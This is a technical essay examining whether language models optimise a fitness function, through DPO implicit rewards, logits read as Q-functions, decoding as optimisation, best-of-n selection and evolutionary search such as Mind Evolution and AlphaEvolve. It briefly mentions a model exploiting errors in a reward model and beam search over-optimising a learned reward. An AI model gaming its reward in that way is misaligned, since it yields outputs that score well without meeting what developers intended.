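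A score for whole texts need not lead to collapse. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) changes the policy-gradient update so that the model learns to match a distribution instead of maximising a score. It replaces the reward that multiplies the ordinary update with the target's score for an output divided by the model's current probability for it, so the update reinforces an output less as that output becomes more common.

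They tested this on strings of 30 binary digits that all contained a fixed pattern. An ordinary model trained on only 500 strings rarely reproduced the pattern. They then built a score that took the pattern into account and trained a second model to match the corresponding distribution. The second model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the first on average. With 20,000 training strings, the ordinary model learned the pattern, and the two models produced it at nearly the same rate.

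### Running the formula backwards

Taking logarithms of the tilted formula and rearranging gives

reward = β × log( trained probability / reference probability ) + β log Z

For the condolence notes at a β of 1, the log-ratios are −0.768, 0.232 and 1.232. Log Z is 0.768, and adding it to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

With real text, Z is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it exactly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without it. As with an ordinary reward model, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, which cancels:

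probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

where s is β times the log-ratio for that answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on this formula, using pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so every s is zero and the formula gives 0.5 for every pair, a loss of 0.693. Once the trained model reaches the tilted distribution, the formula gives 0.731 for the thoughtful note over the decent one, a loss of 0.313. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the change is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

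DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate answers during training. In tests on language models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

This is the best case for the view that trained probabilities encode a reward. The developers never build a scoring network, yet anyone with both models can calculate a score for an answer that neither was trained on. However, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that these rewards often generalise worse than those from an ordinary reward model, because they rely more on superficial features of the tokens.

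### Logits as estimates of future reward

A reward for a whole answer doesn't reveal which tokens earned it. Reinforcement learning handles this with a Q-function, which gives each action the total reward to expect from taking it and then continuing in the best way. When the objective includes the KL penalty, the best policy follows from the Q-function:

probability of a token = e^(Q/β) / (the sum of e^(Q/β) over all tokens)

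This is softmax with Q in place of the logit and β in place of the temperature. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-function for some reward, if that reward also includes the penalty terms for each token.

The researchers looked for token-level rewards in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a person who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 for a management position, then calculated β times the log-ratio for each token. The values for the false salary and position stood out, while those for the other tokens hardly changed. The training data had only shown which of two whole summaries was better, so the model had apparently learned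 to identify which tokens made a summary worse. The researchers present this as a qualitative result based on examples and call for larger studies.

The same theory predicts that searching for a more probable answer is equivalent to searching for one with a higher learned reward. Beam search with five partial sequences raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15%. Wider searches made the summaries much longer and lowered that rate. The researchers take this as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward, which would fit the theory.

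Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, connect token-by-token models with another family. An energy-based model gives each whole text a score and makes its probability proportional to e^score. The tilted distribution has exactly this form, with the reward divided by β plus the log of the reference probability as the score. Blondel and colleagues prove that every energy-based model over texts of limited length corresponds to a token-by-token model with the same probabilities, and the reverse. To get a reward for each token out of an ordinary model, one subtracts:

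reward for a token = its logit − log( the sum of e^logit over the tokens that could follow it )

For the last token, the reward is just the logit.

In the tea example, the logit for "cup" is 3. Suppose the next word must be "slowly" or "carefully", each with a logit of 1, and the text then ends. The log of the sum of these two exponentiated logits is 1.693, so the reward for "cup" is 3 − 1.693 = 1.307. The reward for "slowly" is 1, which brings the total to 2.307. The probability of "cup slowly" is 0.705 × 0.5, and its log is −1.042. Adding 3.349, the log of the sum at the first position, also gives 2.307.

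For every text, the total reward that the formula extracts from an ordinary model is the log-probability of the text plus a constant for the prompt. Saying that the model is optimal for this reward therefore only restates how often it writes each text. Blondel and colleagues derive the result from the chain rule of probability, which expresses the probability of a sequence as a product of step-by-step probabilities, so the result would also apply to a program that produced random weather reports.

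Under the correspondence, the logit for "cup" has to reflect everything that could come after "cup", weighted by how well it scores, so predicting one token at a time doesn't in principle prevent a model from planning ahead. However, the theorem allows the logits to be any function, and a real network may not manage to compute the right one. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) emphasises this limitation, treating each next-token prediction as a separate small energy-based model. In its account, these models capture consistency over short stretches, but training does not explicitly optimise them for coherent reasoning overall.

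The theorem also explains why developers need reinforcement learning even though they can already write down the best policy. Extracting rewards from logits takes one subtraction per token, but calculating logits from a reward for whole texts means working backwards from the end of every possible text. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning to train a token-by-token model to approximate an energy-based model that nobody can sample from efficiently.

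### Rewards from ordinary models

*LC-ERD* (2026) uses a version of the subtraction formula to extract what it calls an endogenous reward from a model's logits, without comparing the model with a reference model. Many different rewards would explain the same probabilities, and the paper obtains a unique one by assuming that the right reward is the smallest by a certain measure. This choice is a convention, because the model would generate exactly the same text if another of these rewards were correct.

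*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* makes a more modest, testable claim. It interprets the softmax step as a chain of energy-based models and calculates mismatches between energies directly from the logits. These mismatches tend to accompany factual errors, so logits can help detect mistakes without further training. A program could use the mismatches as a fitness function, but ordinary generation does not use them.

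*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains a classifier on the internal activations of general language models, rather than on their output, and finds that the classifier predicts reward well. This shows that the activations contain information about how good the reasoning is. But researchers supplied the labels and the classifier does the scoring, so the result does not establish whether the models use this information when they generate text.

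Raw text can supply a reward. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, split web pages about mathematics into beginnings and endings, then trained reward models to score each passage's true ending above endings from other passages. With 11 million tokens and no human labels, the best model gained an average of 7.7 points on RewardBench v2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, and 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. Scores on its safety questions also rose. Ordinary writing therefore already contains some of what developers normally learn from human judges. But extracting it took a separate network and a training objective that compares endings, so the result doesn't show that the original language models were already using such a reward.

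### What the recovered reward leaves open

The log-ratio in DPO avoids the triviality of the tea example because it describes how training changed a model, not everything the model does. But preferences between answers to the same prompt can't determine the constant β log Z, so they don't show whether the model's answer to one prompt is better than its answer to another. Fan and colleagues have the same problem with their reward models, and add a term to the loss that pulls all the scores towards zero.

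The choice of reference model matters more. The trained probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343 imply rewards of 0, 1 and 2 only if the reference model's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reference model had instead given each note a probability of one third, the same trained probabilities would imply rewards of 0, 0.31 and 0.21, and the decent note would have the highest reward. Someone who downloads only the trained model can't tell which set of rewards is right.

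Recovering the rewards also requires knowing β. Assuming β was 2 instead of 1 doubles every recovered reward. GRPO makes their original size even harder to recover, because it normalises the rewards.

The formula describes perfect training. Suppose the developers stop early, when the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The log-ratios then imply rewards of 0, 0.44 and 0.98, about half the true values. Someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell whether training was unfinished or the rewards were small.

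Real training can also fail. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) varied the settings of RLHF on models with 7 billion weights. The loss exploded in 37% of the RLHF runs, and the reward rose during training in only 15%. These figures partly reflect the settings tested and an algorithm that was hard to tune, and developers don't release their failed runs. But a log-ratio from a failed run would still look like a reward.

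The formula yields a reward for any change to a model's probabilities. If random noise added to the weights changed the probabilities of the condolence notes to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the formula would give a reward that the noisy model optimised perfectly. A recovered reward is useful only if it is simpler than the list of changes or predicts something new. The job offer summary partly passes this test, because the log-ratios picked out errors that the researchers had only just inserted.

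Ordinary generation never calculates the log-ratio, because the program runs only the trained model. Proxy tuning is one exception. It leaves a base model's weights unchanged and multiplies its token probabilities by the ratio of a second, tuned model's probabilities to a reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues show that this amounts to adding the second model's implicit reward at each step. Here the program computes the ratio during generation, and changing the ratio changes the next token.

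The Q-function reading is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because every model computes its logits at every step and the decoding rule acts on them. Raising one logit makes the program pick that token more often. But it is hard to say what the logits measure. Adding 10 to both logits after "cup" leaves every probability unchanged, but the extracted reward for "cup" falls from 1.307 to −8.693 and the reward for the next word rises by 10. Because the extracted reward can shift this far without affecting the output, it is unlikely to be something the model is trying to obtain. In a base model, "how often this token comes next" describes the differences between logits just as accurately as "future reward" does, and it is also what the training program scored.

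### Training without the penalty

All of this depends on the KL penalty. Several research groups have replaced KL with other measures of drift, which changes the formula for the best policy and therefore how to invert it. Some developers of reasoning models omit the penalty. Fan and colleagues keep it in their GRPO runs to stabilise training and stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Developers who use a verifier have less reason to worry about such errors.

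Without a penalty, β is zero and the tilted formula is undefined because it divides by β. The objective still favours the highest-scoring answers, but it no longer determines how probability is divided among ties, which are common when a verifier gives only 0 or 1. For example, a reference model might give three possible solutions to a maths problem probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first is wrong and the other two are right. As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted probabilities approach 0, 0.75 and 0.25. This limit is the reference model's distribution given that the solution is correct, so the two correct solutions keep their original ratio of three to one.

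When the penalty is exactly zero, always writing the solution that began with probability 0.3 earns the same full reward, and so does always writing the one that began at 0.1. The policy that training moves towards depends on the starting weights, which solutions the model happens to sample and when the developers stop. Training can therefore collapse onto one solution but doesn't have to, which weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that training without a penalty must end in degeneration.

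The starting model still has a strong influence, because training can reward only the solutions that the model samples. But the log-ratio may no longer resemble the reward. If training ends with all the probability on the solution that began at 0.3, the log-ratio is 1.204 for that solution and minus infinity for the other correct one, even though the verifier gave both a reward of 1.

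## The view that choosing each token is itself an optimisation

The text a language model writes depends on both its probabilities and the decoding rule that uses them to choose each token. Developers mostly choose that rule by trial and error. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, argue that the familiar rules are all solutions to one optimisation problem. If so, a model with frozen weights still takes part in an optimisation each time it writes a token. Their mathematics is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the quantity being optimised should be called fitness.

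### One objective for several rules

Ji and colleagues split the choice of a token into two stages. The decoding rule first picks a distribution over the vocabulary, and the program then draws a token from that distribution or takes its most probable one. Writing q for the distribution, the rule picks the q with the highest value of

average logit under q − λ × Ω(q)

within any limits on which tokens q may use. Ω is a regulariser, a penalty that depends on the shape of the distribution, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

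To get ordinary sampling, they use negative entropy as the regulariser. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

entropy of q = − the sum, over every token, of q(token) · log q(token)

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Subtracting negative entropy means adding entropy, so a distribution does well by having high logits and by being spread out. With the tea logits of 3, 2 and 0 and a λ of 1, the totals are:

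| Distribution | Average logit | Entropy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) | 2.635 | 0.714 | 3.349 |
| Top-k with k = 2 (0.731, 0.269, 0) | 2.731 | 0.582 | 3.313 |
| Greedy choice (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uniform (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.667 | 1.099 | 2.765 |

No other distribution beats softmax here. To see why, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one token to another. Adding probability to a token changes the objective at a rate of

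logit − λ × (1 + log of the token's probability)

Under the uniform distribution the rate is 3.10 for "cup" and 0.10 for "sea", so moving probability from "sea" to "cup" raises the total. At the best distribution no such move can raise the total, so the rates must all be equal. The probabilities that make them equal are e^(logit/λ) divided by its sum over all tokens, which is softmax at a temperature of λ. In the example, all three rates are then 2.349. A token's rate grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, which is why softmax never excludes a token completely.

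Greedy choice is the case where λ is zero. Only the average logit counts then, and it is highest when all the probability is on the token with the highest logit. If two tokens tie for highest, any split between them is equally good, so the program needs a separate rule for breaking ties.

For top-k sampling, Ji and colleagues keep the entropy term and forbid all but the k highest-scoring tokens. The same algebra then gives softmax over the remaining tokens. Top-p differs only in how it selects the allowed tokens. But the objective doesn't explain why anyone would exclude tokens. Dropping "sea" lowers the best possible total from 3.349 to 3.313, so someone who cared only about this objective would keep it.

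Other regularisers produce zero probabilities by themselves. Sparsemax uses half the sum of the squared probabilities as its penalty instead of negative entropy, and with a λ of 2 it gives "cup" 0.75, "pot" 0.25 and "sea" 0. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, credits Noarov and colleagues with an objective that leads to top-k by penalising every token kept.

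The softmax formula is the tilted distribution from reward training, with logits in place of rewards and a reference model that gives every token the same probability. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy, so the two objectives have the same form, although their scores come from different sources.

### A decoding rule designed from the objective

Ji and colleagues also use the objective to design a new rule, Best-of-K, meant for programs that draw several samples and need at least one to be good. It changes the probabilities of the next token and, despite its name, doesn't choose among complete outputs as best-of-n does.

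If a token has probability q on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once in K draws is 1 − (1 − q)^K. In four draws from the softmax probabilities, that chance is 0.992 for "cup", 0.699 for "pot" and 0.133 for "sea". One more percentage point of probability per draw would raise the figure for "pot" by about 1.6 points and the figure for "cup" by only 0.1. Best-of-K adds a bonus for this coverage, which shifts probability towards plausible runners-up. Token weights and a KL penalty for departing from the model's own distribution are meant to stop it from spreading probability over junk tokens.

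No simple formula solves this version, so the program has to search for the answer, which makes it an optimiser whether or not softmax counts as one. It starts from the model's distribution, works out the rate of change for each token, multiplies each probability by e^(step size × rate) and rescales. Ji and colleagues do this five times per token.

At a temperature of 0.9, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 53.0% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500 with plain sampling, 56.2% with top-k limited to 50 tokens, and 71.6% with Best-of-K. Best-of-K used no verifier or extra training and increased the running time by less than a tenth.

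Plain sampling already scored 72.2% at a temperature of 0.1 and 72.6% at 0.25, while the best score for Best-of-K at any temperature was 74.2%. So the rule mostly makes up for the drop in score caused by a high temperature, which an engineer could also avoid by lowering the temperature.

Some of the repair may even be equivalent to lowering the temperature. The follow-up shows that without the coverage bonus, the exact solution is softmax at a lower temperature. The 71.6% came from a λ of 0.2. Without the bonus, and with the same logits in both remaining terms, that setting would multiply the logits by six and raise the probability of "cup" from 0.705 to 0.998. Five steps of the search may not get that far, but they move in that direction.

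The follow-up also tested the components separately, on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.5. Top-k solved 59.8% of the problems at the first attempt. The KL term alone solved 64.4%, and adding a coverage bonus made no difference. With sixteen attempts per problem, where coverage should help more, top-k solved 90.0%, the KL term alone 88.4% and the combination 90.0%. The bonus restored the variety lost to the KL term, but this effect is much smaller than the headline result suggests.

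Solving the problem more exactly didn't help either. At a temperature of 0.7, Best-of-K scored 73.0% with five steps per token, 71.2% with fifteen and 72.8% with twenty. Differences this small may be noise, but if the objective measured how good the answer was, one would hope that more optimisation would produce better answers.

### A random draw and a borrowed score

Optimisation usually selects the best candidate, but in sampling it produces the best distribution, and a random number then picks the token. The program will therefore occasionally write "sea", which has the lowest logit of the three, even though the distribution is optimal. Entropy is a property of the whole distribution, so the objective can't be used to judge whether "sea" was a good pick.

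Random selection doesn't by itself rule out a fitness function. Some evolutionary algorithms also pick parents at random, with better odds for the fitter ones. But they repeat this over many generations, so small advantages accumulate, whereas a sampler draws each token once and doesn't revise it.

The bigger problem with treating the score as a fitness function is that it is the model's own logit, which in a base model reflects only how often a token comes next. If people usually misspell a word in a certain kind of forum post, greedy decoding will continue such a post with the misspelling, because the misspelling has the highest score.

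The same mathematics can also be applied to reward. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) also covers the reinforcement learning version, in which a Q-function replaces the logits. The form of the objective therefore doesn't determine what is maximised, and the objective measures quality only if its input values already do.

### Why the best next token can start a worse sequence

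Ji and colleagues' objective covers one token at a time, and they leave objectives for whole sequences to future work. Greedy choice can therefore miss a more probable sequence, as it did with "cup" and "pot". A slightly larger tree also shows what happens at lower temperatures. The first token is either A, with a probability of 0.6, or B, with 0.4. Three tokens can follow A, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and two can follow B, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

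Greedy choice takes A and then the most likely token after it, which produces a sequence with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The most probable sequence starts with B and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Both greedy choices were optimal by the one-step objective, but they did not produce the most probable sequence.

Lowering the temperature doesn't cure this. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of every next token and rescales at each step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from sharpening whole sequences, where one raises the probability of each complete text to a power and rescales once. As *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) notes, temperature compares next tokens with no information about the answers they lead to. In the tree, the two methods don't even agree on the likeliest sequence:

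| Sequence | Model's probability | Greedy choice | Temperature 0.5 | Whole sequences squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.240 | 1 | 0.321 | 0.226 |
| A, second continuation | 0.210 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.173 |
| A, third continuation | 0.150 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| B, first continuation | 0.360 | 0 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| B, second continuation | 0.040 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the best sequence starting with A becomes more likely to be sampled than the best one starting with B, although the model's own probability for it is much lower.

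A good reply to this is that a rule that uses only the current logits need not be short-sighted, because Blondel and colleagues proved that next-token logits can in principle reflect everything that comes later. In the tree they do reflect it, since A's probability of 0.6 is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with A. But greedy choice needs the probability of the best sequence after each token, 0.24 against 0.36, and the logits reflect the sum instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) describes how the soft sum over future actions becomes a hard maximum as the weight on entropy shrinks to zero. Greedy choice sets that weight to zero for the current token but uses logits that still sum over the later ones.

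This conflict disappears at a temperature of 1. Sampling one token at a time then produces every sequence with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the one-step rule also solves the whole-sequence problem, with log-probability as the score and a λ of 1. The objection that token selection is short-sighted therefore applies to greedy choice and lowered temperatures, but not to sampling at a temperature of 1.

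Sharpening whole sequences properly takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out that getting the right probabilities for the next token requires summing over every possible completion, and it proposes an approximation. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the existing approximations fail to sample the intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

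### Imitating text or finding the right answer

Whether a decoding rule is optimal also depends on what someone wants from the text. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, analyse this for two goals. They assume that training has given the model the true next-token probabilities, so any remaining failure comes from the decoding rule.

When the goal is to imitate the distribution of text, success is measured by the cross-entropy of whole sequences. Plain random sampling, at temperature 1, is always optimal. Any other temperature is optimal only if the text was already completely predictable or completely uniform. Greedy choice has infinite cross-entropy in the tree, because it always writes the same sequence and so gives zero probability to the 76% of texts that differ, and the negative log of zero is infinite.

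The ranking reverses when the goal is a single right answer. A rule that sometimes produces a worse answer has a worse average than one that never does, so only deterministic rules can be optimal (apart from rules that choose at random among equally good answers). Suppose the right answer in the tree is drawn from the model's distribution. Always choosing the most likely sequence is then right 36% of the time, and random sampling is right 25.5% of the time. Greedy choice is right only 24% of the time, so a deterministic rule can still do worse than random sampling.

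The best output also depends on how "right" is defined. Trauger and Tewari use a family of losses that compare the output with the right answer in stretches of N tokens. If N is the full length, only an exact match counts. If N is 1, each token counts separately, and the best output can be a sequence that never occurs. Suppose the five continuations in the tree are all different tokens. B's most likely continuation then never follows A, but an output that puts it after A gets 0.96 tokens right on average, compared with 0.76 for the most likely sequence.

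No polynomial-time rule can find the best output for every distribution if it can only query the model for next-token probabilities. The proof uses a model that assigns equal probability to every next token. A program must check almost every branch to rule out a better output, so the number of checks grows exponentially with output length. This is a worst-case result. In the proof's example, all outputs are equally good, but confirming this is hard.

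Looking a few tokens ahead often helps, but Trauger and Tewari show that it can also produce a less likely sequence. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.408 to the sequence 000, 0.102 to 011, 0.240 to 110 and 0.250 to 111. Greedy choice starts with 0, because the sequences that start with 0 have a total probability of 0.51, and goes on to produce 000, the most likely sequence. A rule that compares pairs of digits starts with 1, because 11 has a probability of 0.49 and 00 has 0.408, and ends up at 111.

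To see how often such traps occur, they ran a simulation on Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The chains had up to eight possible tokens, and the sequences were up to eight tokens long. They generated 200 random chains for each combination of settings, with probabilities ranging from nearly uniform to very peaked. They then found the best sequence by brute force, checking up to 16.8 million candidates per chain, and compared it with the output of the lookahead rules. When every token counted separately, the rules missed the best output about 10% of the time, even for short sequences and very peaked probabilities. The rules did better when only an exact match counted.

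I wouldn't treat the 10% as an estimate for language models, because real text depends on far more than the last token and the simulation counts even a nearly optimal sequence as a miss. But the chains are about the easiest version of the problem, and the rules still failed regularly even with the exact probabilities.

### What "optimises" means here

In softmax sampling, the program exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. The resulting distribution is the best by a certain measure, but the program doesn't compare it with any others. Similarly, diners who split a restaurant bill equally minimise the sum of the squares of what they each pay, even though all they do is divide the total.

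Any rule for choosing tokens can be described as optimising some measure, even a rule that always writes "sea". Ji and colleagues' account is still useful because one short formula covers half a dozen rules that people invented separately and suggests new ones. This makes decoding rules easier to compare and design, but it gives no reason to think that a sampler is pursuing a goal.

The code for greedy choice, beam search and Best-of-K does compare scores or move towards higher ones, so these methods meet the loose definition of having a fitness function. However, their scores mostly measure how likely a token is.

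Engineers can add a different score when choosing tokens. The follow-up describes controlled decoding, which trains a separate function to predict the reward that a partial text will eventually earn, and uses those predictions to adjust the probabilities of each next token. As with proxy tuning, the language model itself doesn't change, but changing the added score can change the next token.

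## The view that the surrounding system supplies the fitness function

Developers can add a fitness function to a language model without changing its weights or probabilities. A program gets several outputs from the model, scores each one and discards those that score badly. The score is a number in ordinary code, so nobody has to reinterpret a logit or a probability as fitness. The program can also measure quality directly, for example by running code that the model wrote, whereas most decoding rules score a token only by its probability.

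### Best-of-n

In best-of-n, the program samples n answers independently and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so doubling them all would not change which answer it keeps.

In the condolence example, the stock phrase, the decent note and the thoughtful note have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns the stock phrase only if all four samples are the stock phrase, which happens with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. It returns the thoughtful note if any sample is thoughtful, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. The decent note gets the remaining 0.53. The average reward is 1.21 and the KL divergence from the model is 0.52. The reward-tilted distribution with the same divergence would average 1.26, so best-of-4 comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence without any training.

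A standard formula limits how far best-of-n can move from the model:

KL( best-of-n ‖ model ) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation starts with the case where no two answers tie. Each answer has a rank u, the share of the model's answers that it beats. In ordinary sampling, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties can only make the divergence smaller, as with the condolence notes, where the upper limit for n = 4 is 0.64.

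The limit is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The compute needed to generate answers grows in proportion to n, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

How much a verifier helps depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. Ten attempts contain at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a perfect verifier will find it. Now suppose the verifier passes every correct answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, it passes on average 20 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If the program makes up to ten attempts and returns the first answer that passes, it returns a correct answer 78% of the time, a wrong one 16% of the time and nothing 6% of the time.

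More attempts would reduce the 6%, but accuracy could not exceed 83%. On a harder problem that the model solves in 1% of its attempts, only 17% of the answers the same verifier accepts would be correct. The verifier's errors therefore reduce accuracy most on the problems where repeated sampling is most needed.

### Scoring answers against each other

A program can also select among samples without a verifier or a reward model. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the answer that would be most useful on average if the right answer were drawn from the model's own samples:

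chosen answer = the candidate y with the highest average of u(y, y′) over all sampled answers y′

Here u(y, y′) is the utility of giving the answer y when y′ is right. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, point out that if u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this amounts to taking a majority vote. For open-ended text, they use a measure of how many words two answers share.

Suppose someone asks how many minutes a walk will take and the model's five samples are 10, 10, 30, 32 and 34. With exact match as the utility, the program returns 10, the only answer that appears twice. If the utility instead falls by one for every minute of error, the program returns 30, which is 9.2 minutes from the samples on average, compared with 13.2 for 10.

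This is literally expected utility maximisation, since an engineer wrote the utility function and the program evaluates it for every pair of samples. Changing the utility function changed the answer from 10 to 30, although the network and its samples stayed the same. But all the evidence about which answer is right comes from the model, so if the model usually makes the same mistake, a majority vote will select it.

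### Rewarding each token

Generating complete answers and discarding most of them wastes computation. A program could instead apply the reward while the model writes. Controlled decoding does this with a separately trained predictor of the final reward, so a new reward requires a new predictor.

Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, avoid the extra training. They trained a small language model to write molecules as strings of characters, with a list of the molecule's properties in the prompt. Given a new reward function, their program takes a sample of property lists from real molecules, scores each list and standardises the scores. It then adjusts each possible next token:

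new logit = log p(token) + γ × average over the lists of [ standardised reward × ( log p(token | list) − log p(token) ) ]

A token gains if it is more likely in molecules with high-scoring properties than in general, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose there are only two lists, one for a soluble molecule with a standardised reward of 1 and one for an insoluble molecule with a standardised reward of −1. The next token can be O or C. The probability of O is 0.2 in general, 0.4 for soluble molecules and 0.1 for insoluble ones. The log-ratios for O are therefore 0.693 and −0.693. Multiplying each by its reward and averaging the results gives 0.693. With γ at 2, this multiplies the weight of O by four. The same calculation multiplies the weight of C by two thirds. After rescaling, the probability of O rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the program samples from the new probabilities.

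Peysakhovich and Berman tested 24 reward functions of the kind a medicinal chemist might want, such as one that favours molecules likely to reach the brain. On their scale, 0 is the unguided model's average and 1 is the reward for an ideal list of properties. Guidance with 2 lists scored 0.16 on average, 8 lists scored 0.44 and 64 lists scored 0.56. Reinforcement learning scored 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.76 after 2,000, but a few reward functions with no upper limit raised its average. The median scores were 0.56 for 64 lists and 0.59 for 2,000 steps.

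Guidance is slow because every list requires its own pass through the network for every token, but a chemist can change the reward function and see different molecules immediately, without retraining.

### Evolving plans

Best-of-n stops after one selection, whereas evolutionary search makes new candidates from the selected ones. A language model is well suited to this step because it can sensibly rewrite a plan or program, which random character changes would usually break.

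Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, applied this to plans written in ordinary English. A typical task is a five-day trip from Seattle to Los Angeles and San Diego for $800, with private hotel rooms and at least one Japanese dinner. Their system, Mind Evolution, works as follows:

1. The model writes several plans independently.
2. A fitness function, which the researchers wrote in ordinary code for each type of task, deducts points for every broken constraint and lists the problems in words.
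3. The program picks up to five plans as parents, with better odds for those with higher scores.
4. The model first plays a critic who analyses the parents and their problems, then an author who writes an improved plan. It revises that plan several times in the same way.
5. The new plans join the population, and the program repeats the process until a plan meets every constraint or ten generations have passed.

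The program runs four separate populations, called islands, to preserve variety. It copies good plans from one island to the next, and every three generations it replaces the plans on the two weakest islands with strong ones from the whole population.

The odds in the third step come from a softmax over the fitness scores. At a temperature of 1, plans with scores of 0, −1 and −3 would become parents with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the same probabilities as "cup", "pot" and "sea". The formula is the same, but these scores measure how well a plan meets the traveller's requirements.

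Lee and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by current standards, on 180 problems from the TravelPlanner benchmark. Best-of-n and Mind Evolution could each generate up to 800 plans per problem.

| Method | Problems solved | Average model calls | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 1 | $0.001 |
| Best-of-n | 55.6% | 472 | $0.47 |
| Ten plans, each revised repeatedly | 82.8% | 280 | $2.75 |
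| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 174 | $0.29 |

The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro then solved the remaining eight problems with the same method.

Selection doesn't explain all of this improvement. The system solved only 46.1%, fewer than best-of-n, when it ran without the critic, the task-specific questions in its prompt, the written feedback and the model's help in choosing plans for the island resets. Adding the critic raised this to 71.1%, then the questions raised it to 76.1%, the written feedback to 91.1% and the model's help with resets to 95.6%. Lee and colleagues suspect that best-of-n did badly because the task description omits some rules, such as returning to the starting city, and the model learns of them only from feedback. Selection did matter on a harder test with ten-city itineraries, where four islands solved 87.5% and a single population of the same total size solved 77.4%.

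Mind Evolution also works on tasks that are hard to formalise but easy to check. In one test, the model had to hide a sequence of numbers in a poem or story by choosing a code word for each number. Best-of-n solved 1% of these problems, while Mind Evolution solved 46.5%.

### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs. Its white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), restricts it to problems where a program can evaluate the candidates. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. In each round, AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs in a prompt, and a language model writes modified versions. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the best go into a database as parents for later rounds.

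In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They call the evaluator the "fitness function" and the language model the source of variation. One problem is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. An evaluator could count the lines and subtract a penalty for every forbidden shape.

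Calling a language model is slow, but checking an arrangement of lines takes almost no time. Georgiev and colleagues therefore usually evolved programs that search for arrangements rather than programs that produce one directly, so one call to the model can lead to millions of checks. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far, and its score is the best result it finds.

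AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. Georgiev and colleagues found that it was good at getting results that known methods could reach but nobody had had time to work out, and that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

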